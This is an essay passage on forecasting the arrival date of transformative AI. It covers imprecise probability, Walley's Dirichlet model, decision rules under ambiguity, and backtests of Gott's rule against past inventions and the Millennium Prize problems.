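Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. If transformative AI comes in 2035 or later, other companies may lead the field, China may have built its own chip industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans tailored to today's companies and governments could then be useless, while a research field or an institution founded now could have grown for a decade.

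The main objection is that most effort should go to preparing for early arrival anyway. Work aimed at the next few years is more concrete, fewer people are doing it, and it addresses the most dangerous case. Some advisers therefore tell people to take on only projects that will produce results within a year or two.

Ord accepts these advantages but thinks the gain from a better long project is often larger. He considered whether to write another book, which would take about five years to have an effect. With a one in five chance that AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is worth choosing over a quick project if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good. At a 50% chance, it would have to do at least twice as much good. Ord believes founding an organisation or a field can do ten or a hundred times as much.

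This calculation covers only the risk of finishing too late. Ord concedes that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more. If neglect makes quick work five times as valuable, the book has to do 6.25 times as much good instead of 1.25. Two people could therefore share Ord's distribution and still disagree about whether to write the book. He thinks some people can work on early arrival and others on late arrival, so individuals need not hedge as long as somebody covers both.

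### A committee of forecasters

Someone who refuses to pick one probability distribution can represent their belief with a set or range of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee. Each member has a complete and precise probability distribution, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. When evidence arrives, every member updates in the normal way.

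The three forecasters who applied indifference to years, to logarithms and to rates could form such a committee. They put the chance of AI arriving within ten years at 1%, 33% and 90%, so the committee's answer is between 1% and 90%. The committee still agrees on some things, for example that AI is more likely to arrive within twenty years than within ten.

The philosopher James Joyce supports this approach with an argument about evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates it with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles. The second holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio. We know nothing about the colours in the third. The chance of drawing black from the first urn is one half. For the third, the principle of indifference gives an answer that depends on how we divide up the colours. Joyce thinks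 that anyone who gives a precise probability for the second or third urn is claiming evidence they do not have.

Imprecise probability also deals with the conflict between waits and rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jake Chandler points out that someone with no opinion about a quantity should treat ranges of equal width alike, and should also have no opinion about its reciprocal. No single distribution satisfies both conditions, but the set of all distributions does.

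### When the evidence is silent

The philosopher of science John Norton raises a more fundamental objection. In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), he distinguishes evidence that fails to support a claim from evidence that supports its denial. Suppose Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, has different values in other universes. If we know nothing about how those values arise, we have no evidence about whether the constant lies in some narrow range. If we know that a random process scatters the values widely, we have good evidence that the constant lies outside that range. He argues that a probability distribution gives the narrow range a low probability in both cases, so it gives values outside the range a high probability even when no evidence supports them.

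The forecaster made this mistake by spreading probability evenly over a thousand years and so becoming 99% sure that AI was more than ten years away. Norton calls it the inductive disjunctive fallacy, because merely joining many unsupported possibilities with "or" seems to produce strong support.

Later evidence does not always remove the effect of an arbitrary prior. Suppose a forecaster arbitrarily gives one decade nineteen times the probability of the next, and evidence then rules out all decades except these two. The forecaster ends up 95% confident in the first decade, even though the evidence did not favour it over the second.

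Norton proposes giving the value 1 to claims that are certain, 0 to claims that are impossible, and the same neutral value to every other claim. He argues that completely neutral evidence supports "within ten years" exactly as much as "not within ten years", and likewise for twenty years. "Within twenty years" must have at least as much support as "within ten", which it includes, and "not within ten years" must have at least as much as "not within twenty" for the same reason. These conditions hold together only if all four claims have equal support. Norton also rejects sets of probabilities, arguing that they imitate this logic with numbers that still have to add up to one.

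His diagnosis is more useful than his remedy. A plan cannot be based on a neutral value that is the same for "next year" and "some time in the next thousand years". Eva's objection also applies in full, because someone who held that value would not pay a penny to swap a bet on the first for a bet on the second. The neutral value is also meant for *complete* ignorance, and anyone who knows about the past seventy years of AI research is not completely ignorant.

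### Walley's model and seventy failures

The statistician Peter Walley found a way to begin with almost no opinion and still learn from a record. His standard example, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, is a bag of marbles of unknown colours. He requires that a forecast of the next colour not depend on how someone divides up the possible colours. His imprecise Dirichlet model meets this requirement by adding a few imaginary draws of unspecified colour to the record.

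Laplace's rule adds two imaginary draws as well, but it fixes one as a success and one as a failure. Walley allows every division of them, including fractions. With a successes in n trials and s imaginary draws, the chance that the next trial succeeds therefore runs from

a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s)

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) gives 1 and 2 as the suggested values of s. With 70 failed years, no successes and s = 2, the chance of transformative AI next year is between 0 and 2/72 (2.8%).

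For ten years, the top of the range comes from the committee member who counts both imaginary draws as successes. This member gives the next year a 70/72 chance of failure, the year after that 71/73, and so on. Most of the terms cancel:

70/72 × 71/73 × … × 79/81 = (70 × 71)/(80 × 81) ≈ 77%

The chance of success within ten years is then about 23%. The member who counts both draws as failures gives no chance at all, and the same method covers other periods:

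| Period | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0 to 1.4% | 0 to 2.8% |
| Next ten years | 0 to 12.5% | 0 to 23% |
| Next thirty years | 0 to 30% | 0 to 51% |
| Next hundred years | 0 to 59% | 0 to 83% |

Two familiar forecasts fall within these ranges. Gott's rule gives the top value in the s = 1 column, and Laplace's rule, at 12% for ten years, is about halfway up the s = 2 range. A forecaster who quotes either one has chosen a particular prior, and the record of failures does not determine that choice.

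In 1956 the probability range for the next ten years was 0 to 100%, and after ten failures it was still 0 to 74%. Failures reduce the upper bound, but the lower bound stays at zero until there is a success. The starting date matters as much as it did for Gott. If the count begins in 2012, there are only 14 failures and the ten-year range is 0 to 65%.

Ord's distribution gives a chance of a little over 40% that transformative AI arrives within ten years, well above the range of 0 to 23%. The two are compatible because Ord uses evidence about AI systems, while Walley's model uses only the count. But anyone who counts from 1956 and forecasts more than 23% needs evidence beyond the count to justify the excess.

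### Beliefs that never move

A committee that contains every possible opinion cannot learn from evidence. Suppose its members' probabilities for early arrival cover everything between 0 and 100%, and they then see evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 in favour of it. A member who started at 1% moves to about 50%, but another who started at 0.01% moves to about 1%, and members who started even lower fill in the probabilities below that. Every member's probability has risen, yet the committee still covers everything between 0 and 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

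Walley's model avoids most of the problem because a small s limits how strongly any prior in the set can resist evidence. If s could be arbitrarily large, the set would include priors that seventy failures barely change, and the range of probabilities would never shrink. Walley accepted this. He thought a completely open prior was a trivial state of mind, and that people with real problems should start with something slightly narrower.

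Joyce accepts that beliefs will sometimes be stuck in this way. Vallinder replies that Joyce cannot limit the problem to a few cases. If the set must include every probability distribution compatible with the evidence, a person with no evidence has to include nearly all of them, and almost none of their beliefs can ever move. People can avoid this by choosing, largely by judgement, which distributions to exclude at the start, but they then lose much of their advantage over someone who simply chooses one number.

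The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the option of removing members of the set that gave very low probability to what actually happened. For AI, this would remove the members that were optimistic in 1956 and leave the pessimistic ones, since a member that predicts permanent failure has never been wrong. The philosopher Seamus Bradley thinks the difficulty is manageable, and argues that some imprecise models do better than single probabilities at coherence, at learning and at ignoring irrelevant differences in how a problem is presented. Walley's model does learn from the count of failures, though only by lowering the upper end of its range for success.

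### White's coin and Elga's bets

Roger White's objection concerns evidence that seems irrelevant. Suppose your committee puts the probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2040 at between 20% and 80%. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin and writes the true statement, "AI by 2040" or "no AI by 2040", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The friend covers up the head and tail so you can't tell which side is which, then tosses the coin. It lands with "AI by 2040" facing up.

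Before the toss, every committee member gave heads a probability of 50%. Now they know the coin landed heads only if AI will arrive by 2040, so the committee's range for heads has widened to 20% to 80%. The range would have been the same if the other statement had faced up. White finds it absurd that a precise belief about a fair coin should give way to a wide range whichever statement you see. He adds that if you know you will end up with a range of 20% to 80%, you should hold that range already.

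Joyce replies that a range only summarizes a belief, and that the belief itself is the whole committee. A member who was 80% confident in AI by 2040 gives heads 80% after the first result and 20% after the second. The two results therefore leave the committee in different states, although the ranges match. Ten people who disagreed about AI would likewise come to disagree about heads on seeing the coin, and none of them would be unreasonable. This seems right, but anyone who reports only a range leaves out information that the committee needs for its next update.

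Adam Elga uses two bets to argue for giving a single probability. The first loses $10 if AI arrives by 2040 and wins $15 otherwise. The second wins $15 if AI arrives by then and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But for someone whose probabilities range from 20% to 80%, each bet on its own is favorable at some probabilities in the range and unfavorable at others, so they may turn down the first and then the second, and miss the certain gain.

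Several philosophers answered that a sensible rule would consider both bets together and forbid refusing both, and Elga conceded the point in an erratum. Others think refusing both can be legitimate, or say that beliefs are not wrong just because they cause trouble with decisions. Governments can face a similar problem. A government that rejects emergency preparations because AI may come late, and rejects long-term institutions because it may come early, could end up worse off whenever AI arrives than if it had paid for both.

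A more radical worry is that if the ranges are wide enough, we can't compare any two actions. DiGiovanni makes an argument of this kind, which relies on the feeling that any precise number would be arbitrary. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* grants that precise numbers feel arbitrary, but replies that we can be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than we can be in all the premises of an argument that we can't tell.

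### Using the numbers in public

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on probabilities of this kind. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a forecast: the record of similar events, a tested theory, and personal judgement. For human extinction by AI they find no similar events and no adequate theory. That leaves judgement, and nobody can measure how well a forecaster predicts unique events. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a hunch expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

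Their essay is about extinction. Dates are somewhat easier to estimate, because forecasters can test their predictions on nearer milestones. But Davidson calls his own reference classes weak, so much of the criticism applies to dates too. It matters most for a policy that is worthwhile at 20% and harmful at 5%, and matters little for one that is worthwhile even at 1%. A government that does nothing is also making a decision that some probabilities would justify and others would not.

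In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) argues that people disagree over such numbers partly because they have different habits for stating probabilities. By Knightian uncertainty, he means flaws and gaps in a person's model of the world that the model itself cannot reveal. For example, someone asked two centuries ago to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 would have considered only the sciences they could imagine and missed computer science. People who follow "inside view norms" report what their model implies, while those who follow "Knightian norms" first adjust for the chance that the model is badly wrong. When someone using inside view norms says "90%", a listener using Knightian norms hears an absurd claim to see the future, and the two argue about that claim instead of about AI.

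Ngo advises speakers to describe their models. "I see no obstacle that would take more than ten years" is easier to discuss than "AI will arrive by 2036". He suggests that the best explicit report would have three parts, such as 40% yes, 30% no and 30% for what the speaker may have failed to imagine. This is equivalent to an imprecise probability of 40% to 70%. He admits that in practice people add the third part to whichever side does not carry the burden of proof, which is another way of treating a lack of support for one side as support for the other.

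Doubting a model does not by itself make a forecast later. A commenter on Ngo's post points out that model uncertainty is reassuring only if the underlying prior is. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of AI within ten years, and the forecaster gives the model 60% weight and a fallback prior the rest. The combined probability is 53% if the fallback is Laplace's 12%, and 61% if it is the log-uniform prior's 33%.

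### Choosing without one probability

Many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, yet prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single probability of drawing blue fits both choices, because the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. A person who judges each bet by its worst case can make both choices consistently.

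To see how such rules apply to AI, suppose a committee puts the chance of arrival within ten years somewhere from 10% to 60%. The benefits below are invented:

| Plan | Benefit if early | Benefit if late | Expected benefit at 10% | Expected benefit at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparation | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Long-term projects | 0 | 8 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Half of each | 7 | 6 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

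A permissive rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi allows any plan that is best under at least one probability in the range. All three plans qualify here, so the rule doesn't help choose between them. A worst-case rule picks the plan whose lowest expected benefit is highest, which is half of each, at 6.1. A regret rule picks the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best plan is smallest. This is also half of each, with a shortfall of at most 1.1, compared with 3.6 for long-term projects and 4.4 for emergency preparation.

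A forecaster with a single probability of 35% would also split the money evenly, but only because the first half of the money is assumed to do more good than the second. Without that assumption, an even split brings a benefit of 5 whatever happens. The forecaster would then put everything into long-term projects, which have an expected benefit of 5.2, while someone using the worst-case or regret rule would still split the money.

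Ord would favour a single probability here. He counts planning to minimise regret among the common errors about AI dates, because feeling foolish when AI makes a project obsolete does not show that the project was a bad choice. Another weakness of the worst-case rule is that adding one extreme member to the committee can change the decision, however implausible that member's opinion.

Some decisions need no special rule because every prior in the set leads to the same choice. If a precaution costs 1 and saves 50 should AI arrive within ten years, it is worth taking at any probability above 2%. Karnofsky reasoned this way in 2016, when a chance of "at least 10%" within twenty years was enough for his purposes. Walley's model cannot supply such a minimum, because its lower limit stays at zero until the first success. A forecaster who wants every prior in the set to support the precaution has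 to find other grounds, such as what AI systems can already do, for excluding the priors that give the lowest probabilities.

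## How the rules would have done on past inventions and open problems

We can apply Gott's rule, a log-uniform prior and Davidson's method to powered flight as of 1901, then compare their forecasts with the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. Tests like this show the forecast each rule would have given people who were as unsure about flight as we are about transformative AI. But a tester who knows the answers can easily choose cases and dates that make any rule look good, so designing the test needs as much care as interpreting the results.

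### Designing the test

Before calculating anything, the tester has to choose a starting date, an assessment date and a precise definition of the target event. On the assessment date, an imaginary forecaster applies the rule using only what people knew then. The event needs a precise definition because a term like "fusion power" can have several meanings. It could mean a reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the fuel, which a Californian laboratory achieved in December 2022, or a power station that supplies a grid, which nobody has built.

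The tester also needs a way to score the forecasts, usually the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 20% scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

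The choice of deadline can also introduce hindsight. A tester who asks what chance a rule gave flight "by 1903" has picked that year knowing that the first powered flight happened then. Fixed periods, such as ten and thirty years from the assessment date, avoid this.

Testing a rule at every moment of a single wait is also a mistake. The blog post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* does this with bathing machines, the wheeled huts that took swimmers to the sea, which were in use for about 185 years. The post multiplies their age in each year by a fixed number to predict their total lifespan, and counts a prediction as correct if it is within 25% of the truth. The best multiplier, 1.25, works for only 40% of the bathing machine's history, and the post concludes that the Lindy effect is usually wrong. But a multiplier of 1.25 would get the same 40% for anything, because its predictions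 are within 25% of the truth only during the last two fifths of a thing's life, however long it lasts.

Choosing the cases is harder, because famous surprises are a biased sample. People remember experts' doubts that soon proved wrong, but few now quote those who correctly doubted in the 1950s that fusion would soon supply cheap electricity. A fair test therefore has to include inventions that people expected and are still waiting for.

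### Five inventions

Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction are the usual examples of inventions that surprised the experts. A fusion power station that supplies a grid, a licensed vaccine against HIV, and a crewed landing on Mars are still awaited. The forecast below for each of the five begins in January of a year in which a well-placed person made a notable prediction about it.

The starting dates are debatable. The count for the airplane could start in 1799, when George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, or in 1891, when Otto Lilienthal began his glider flights. The count for the chain reaction starts with the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. The count for fusion starts in 1951, when Lyman Spitzer began work on a reactor at Princeton, and the count for the vaccine starts in 1984, when American researchers announced that they had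 found the virus that causes AIDS. The count for Mars starts in 1952, when Wernher von Braun published a detailed plan for an expedition.

The log-uniform prior covers waits of 1 to 1,000 years from the starting date, and Davidson's method uses his preferred first-trial probability of 1/300. Each cell shows the chance of arrival within ten years of the starting date, followed by the chance within thirty.

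| Invention and assessment date | Counted from | Gott's rule | Log-uniform prior | Davidson's 1/300 | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901 | 1799 | 9%, 23% | 4%, 11% | 2%, 7% | 1903 |
| Powered flight, 1901 | 1891 | 50%, 75% | 15%, 30% | 3%, 9% | 1903 |
| Nuclear chain reaction, 1933 | 1896 | 21%, 45% | 7%, 18% | 3%, 8% | 1942 |
| Fusion power station, 1976 | 1951 | 29%, 55% | 9%, 21% | 3%, 8% | not yet |
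| HIV vaccine, 1997 | 1984 | 43%, 70% | 13%, 28% | 3%, 9% | not yet |
| Crewed landing on Mars, 1969 | 1952 | 37%, 64% | 11%, 25% | 3%, 9% | not yet |

For flight, the result of Gott's rule depends most on the starting date. The rule gives a 3% chance of a flight by the end of 1903 counting from Cayley and 23% counting from Lilienthal. Davidson's setting gives less than 1% from either date. For the chain reaction, the starting date makes an even bigger difference. Gott's rule gives about a 20% chance of a chain reaction by 1942 counting from 1896, and 91% counting from the discovery of the neutron in 1932. In hindsight the neutron was the right place to start, because neutrons carry the reaction from one nucleus to the next, but hardly anyone had reason to think so in January 1933.

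The Brier scores for the five inventions are:

| Rule | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, flight from Cayley | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Gott's rule, flight from Lilienthal | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Log-uniform prior, flight from Cayley | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Log-uniform prior, flight from Lilienthal | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Davidson's 1/300, either date | 0.38 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

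A constant forecast of 50% beats all the rules, mostly because of how the sample was built. Two of the five inventions arrived within ten years, which is close to half, so a 50% forecast was unlikely to do badly. If the list had contained two successes and twenty failures, Davidson's setting would have easily beaten both Gott's rule and the constant 50%.

Whoever chooses the inventions for the test can in effect choose which rule wins. Over ten years, Gott's rule does better than Davidson's setting only if more than about a fifth of the inventions in the test arrive in that time, or nearly two fifths if the count for flight starts with Cayley. Nobody knows the true share, because nobody has a complete list of the inventions that people were seriously trying to make in, say, 1930. Davidson estimates a 25% chance of success in a century of effort, which implies about 3% in the first decade.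 If he is right, a representative sample would favour his setting.

The awaited inventions are on the list because they are still missing, so they can mislead in the opposite direction from the surprises. From the same assessment dates, Gott's rule gives fusion a 67% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, the vaccine 70% and the Mars landing 77%. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them still being missing would be about 2%. Because of how they were selected, this is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks.

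### What the experts said

Wilbur Wright is the best-known example of an expert who was wrong about his own invention. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He was recalling the remark seven years later, and Orville remembered it differently. Fred Kelly's authorised biography of the brothers gives the figure as a thousand years. Both versions place the remark in the summer of 1901, when the brothers' new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated.

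If "fifty years" was Wilbur's median and the hazard was constant, he was giving flight about a 3% chance by the end of 1903. Gott's rule gives the same chance counting only from Cayley's date, so by this measure Wilbur did no better than the rule, even though he knew the most about the problem.

The *New York Times* was far more pessimistic. On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, it estimated in an editorial that mathematicians and mechanics would need "from one million to ten million years" to build one that worked. The Wrights flew 69 days later. Even the lower figure, read as a median, implies a chance of about one in eight million that anyone would fly so soon. But the editorial is evidence about forecasts by journalists, who had watched one machine fail and knew little about the Wrights' work in Dayton.

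Ernest Rutherford was certainly an expert. According to *The Times*, he told a meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes this as a remark about fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He was right about that method but wrong to extend his verdict to methods nobody had yet thought of. The newspaper report annoyed Leo Szilard, who soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction carried by neutrons.

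Yudkowsky also reports that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The number seems to come from Szilard's later account of a conversation in which Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per cent. This was hardly a blunder, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and Gott's rule, applied at the start of 1939, gives a chain reaction a 9% chance by the end of 1942. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later said net power from fission would be fifty years off if it was possible at all, but says he has lost the source.

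Other scientists shared Fermi's doubts. Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* describes a 1940 article in *Scientific American* that reassured readers that uranium would not blow up New York. French physicists had started a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water, and it had died out because the neutrons were moving too fast to split many more atoms. The physicists warned that this might be true only of their own set-up, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general. Engineers then changed the set-up. They built reactors that slowed the neutrons down, and bombs from materials that fast neutrons can split. Sandberg concludes that evidence against something under known conditions counts for little if people can deliberately change the conditions.

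Experts expected the inventions that have not arrived to come too soon, the opposite mistake. Homi Bhabha, who presided over a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1976 an American government plan set out programmes to demonstrate a fusion power plant between about 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget. It also described a budget too low to ever produce one, and actual spending stayed close to that level or below it. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and in 1997 President Bill Clinton set a goal of developing one within ten. Von Braun told a White House panel in 1969 that astronauts could land on Mars in 1982.

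These optimists were not all experts, and some were stating goals or asking for money. Von Braun's date also depended on political will, not just engineering. Still, Gott's rule would have been a useful check on several of their forecasts. In 1997 it would have given an HIV vaccine a 43% chance of arriving within Clinton's ten-year target, and the other two rules would have given much lower chances.

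None of the sceptics in these stories said they didn't know. Wilbur Wright gave a number of years, Rutherford dismissed the idea and Fermi gave a probability. Their remarks are good evidence that experts can be too confident that something is far off. They are weaker evidence about experts who say they don't understand the problem, and nobody seems to have collected examples of experts saying this before past inventions.

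### Seven problems chosen in 2000

To avoid choosing cases with hindsight, we need a list fixed in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute published one on 24 May 2000, offering $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems that had "defied all attempts" over many years (Clay Mathematics Institute, *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). The institute chose 2000 because it was a round number, not because any of the problems seemed close to a solution, so the year is a fairly good stand-in for Gott's random moment.

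The table measures each problem's age from the year someone posed it and gives the chance, under Gott's rule, of a solution between the start of 2000 and the end of 2026.

| Problem | Year posed | Gott's rule in 2000 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 16% | proved, November 2026 |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 22% | proved, 2002–2003 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | 1934 | 29% | solved, September 2026 |
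| Hodge conjecture | 1950 | 35% | open |
| Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap | 1954 | 37% | half proved, October 2026 |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 1965 | 44% | open |
| P versus NP | 1971 | 48% | open |

Some of the dates are approximate. The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow date from the 19th century, but in 1934 Jean Leray did the founding work on whether a smooth flow can break down. Yang and Mills wrote down their theory in 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*), and mathematicians wanted a rigorous version only some time later.

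The probabilities add up to 2.3, which is the expected number of solutions under the rule. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. The next solution came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. In late October the company proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is half of that problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That makes three complete solutions and half of another.

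According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that its construction was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the proof relies on. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

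None of the 2026 solutions has won a prize yet, because the rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). A fourth solution may be on the way, since Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* reported in September that the company was close to solving the Hodge conjecture.

### The count fits, the clustering does not

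Gott's rule did well, predicting 2.3 solutions when there were three. If the problems were independent, the chance of three or more under the rule was about 42%. The other rules did worse. The log-uniform prior predicted about one solution and Davidson's setting about half of one, although Davidson chose that setting for AGI rather than mathematics.

The good result depends on when the test ends. At the end of August 2026, the expected number of solutions under the rule was almost the same, but only one problem had been solved. Even that was not a bad miss, because the rule implied about a 26% chance of one solution or none. With only seven problems, a wide range of outcomes would have counted as a fit.

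Gott's rule did badly at predicting *which* problems people would solve. It gives the lowest probabilities to the oldest problems, but the three that people solved completely were the three oldest. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 35. Counting Yang–Mills as unsolved, the rule's Brier score is 0.36. Giving every problem the same one-in-three chance, which keeps the expected total at 2.3, would have produced a better score, 0.25. The forecasts were worse here because they assumed that an older process tends to last longer, which even some of Gott's critics accept. One possible reason the assumption failed is that the most famous problems attract the most work. Seven cases are too few to establish that, but they give a forecaster some reason to doubt that a long wait is always a sign of a harder problem.

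The timing fits the rule less well. At the start of September 2026, with six problems still open, the expected number of solutions in the next three months under Gott's rule was 0.02. If the problems were independent, the chance of two complete solutions in those months was about 1 in 6,500. That figure somewhat exaggerates the surprise, because we chose those three months after seeing what happened. The chance that two of the seven problems would be solved within three months of each other, at any point in the 27 years, was about 4%. This is still low, and it does not count the half-solution of Yang–Mills that came between the two complete solutions.

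The obvious explanation is that the problems were not independent, because all of the autumn's results came from AI. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million in computing and electricity. Better AI raised the hazard rate of every problem at once. Gott's rule uses each problem's age separately, so it cannot represent a shared cause.

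A shared cause can change the range of likely outcomes without changing the expected total. Imagine seven problems, each with a one-in-three chance of being solved. If they are independent, the chance of solving none is about 6%. If all seven depend on the same new method, which has a one-in-three chance of appearing, the chance of solving none is 67% and the chance of solving all seven is 33%. The expected number is 2.3 in both cases, so a forecaster who checks only the total could be badly wrong about whether the solutions will arrive together.

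Forecasts for the remaining problems should also rise or fall together. On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Gott's rule gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.15% chance of being solved within three months, the same as if there had been no announcement. Learning that AI could solve one problem of this difficulty was good reason to raise that figure a great deal. Progress on the obstacles to transformative AI may be linked in the same way. Davidson's model in which AGI requires several separate achievements treats their chances as independent. If one advance can remove several obstacles, AGI could follow soon after a long period of little progress on most of them.

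Mathematicians who knew the field had some warning that the Navier–Stokes problem might be solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) recalls that breakthroughs in related work had raised hopes of a solution in recent years. A rule based on the problem's age could not have used that evidence.

### How long conjectures usually last

Larger collections of conjectures can test the idea that old problems last longer. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts took conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and resolved. Davidson's 1-in-170 yearly chance comes from this work. The data fit a constant hazard with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has about a 50% chance of being resolved in the next 117 years, however old it is.

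*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) studied 144 conjectures, also from Wikipedia. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them by January 2012. Hisano and Sornette could not reject the simplest model, in which each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year. At that rate, the expected number of the seven prize problems solved by the end of 2026 is 1.7, compared with 1.0 at the rate from AI Impacts.

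A constant hazard would contradict Gott's rule, but the evidence for a constant hazard is weak. Hisano and Sornette tried three other families of curves, which fit their data almost equally well. People also forget many minor conjectures, especially those settled within a few decades, while very hard ones become famous. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it.

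Hisano and Sornette were revisiting a 2010 forecast by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland in *New Scientist*. Arbesman and Courtland had used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate about a 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. One reader objected that the sample left out every problem that was still open, which makes waits look shorter than they are.

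Hisano and Sornette's own estimate of 41% also looks too high. P versus NP was still open in 2012, and at 1% a year it had only an 11% chance of being solved in the next twelve years. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but if the rate had grown by 2% a year, as they estimate, the chance would still be only about 13%. A rate of 1% does give 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024, so they may have calculated the chance for a newly posed problem and ignored the 41 years it had already gone unsolved. Gott's rule at least takes those years into account, and it gives 23% for 2012 to 2024.

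Hisano and Sornette's main conclusion has held up better than their estimate. They warn that conditions in mathematics change too much for past waits to be much help in predicting future ones. A 2011 *New Scientist* article had made the same objection, citing the growing number of mathematicians and better tools, including computers. In 2026 the tools improved much faster than the number of mathematicians ever had.

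### Large collections of technology forecasts

Several researchers have checked dozens of forecasts at a time instead of picking out famous ones. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2017) calls the book one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002 and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because steady trends in its power and cost were already visible in 1967.

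Kahn and Wiener's list is useful because they wrote it in advance. Davidson's setting would have given a new project about a 10% chance of success in those 33 years, far below the success rate in any of these fields. The gap doesn't refute the setting, because Davidson meant it for very ambitious projects, while Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they expected to arrive. But it shows that the right prior depends heavily on whether transformative AI resembles the average item on a futurist's list or the hardest one.

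Military forecasts seem to have done even better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 predictions for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior army scientists to score each one from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, and those about physical technology, such as guns and armour, averaged 0.65. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeats the overall figure of 76% or better.

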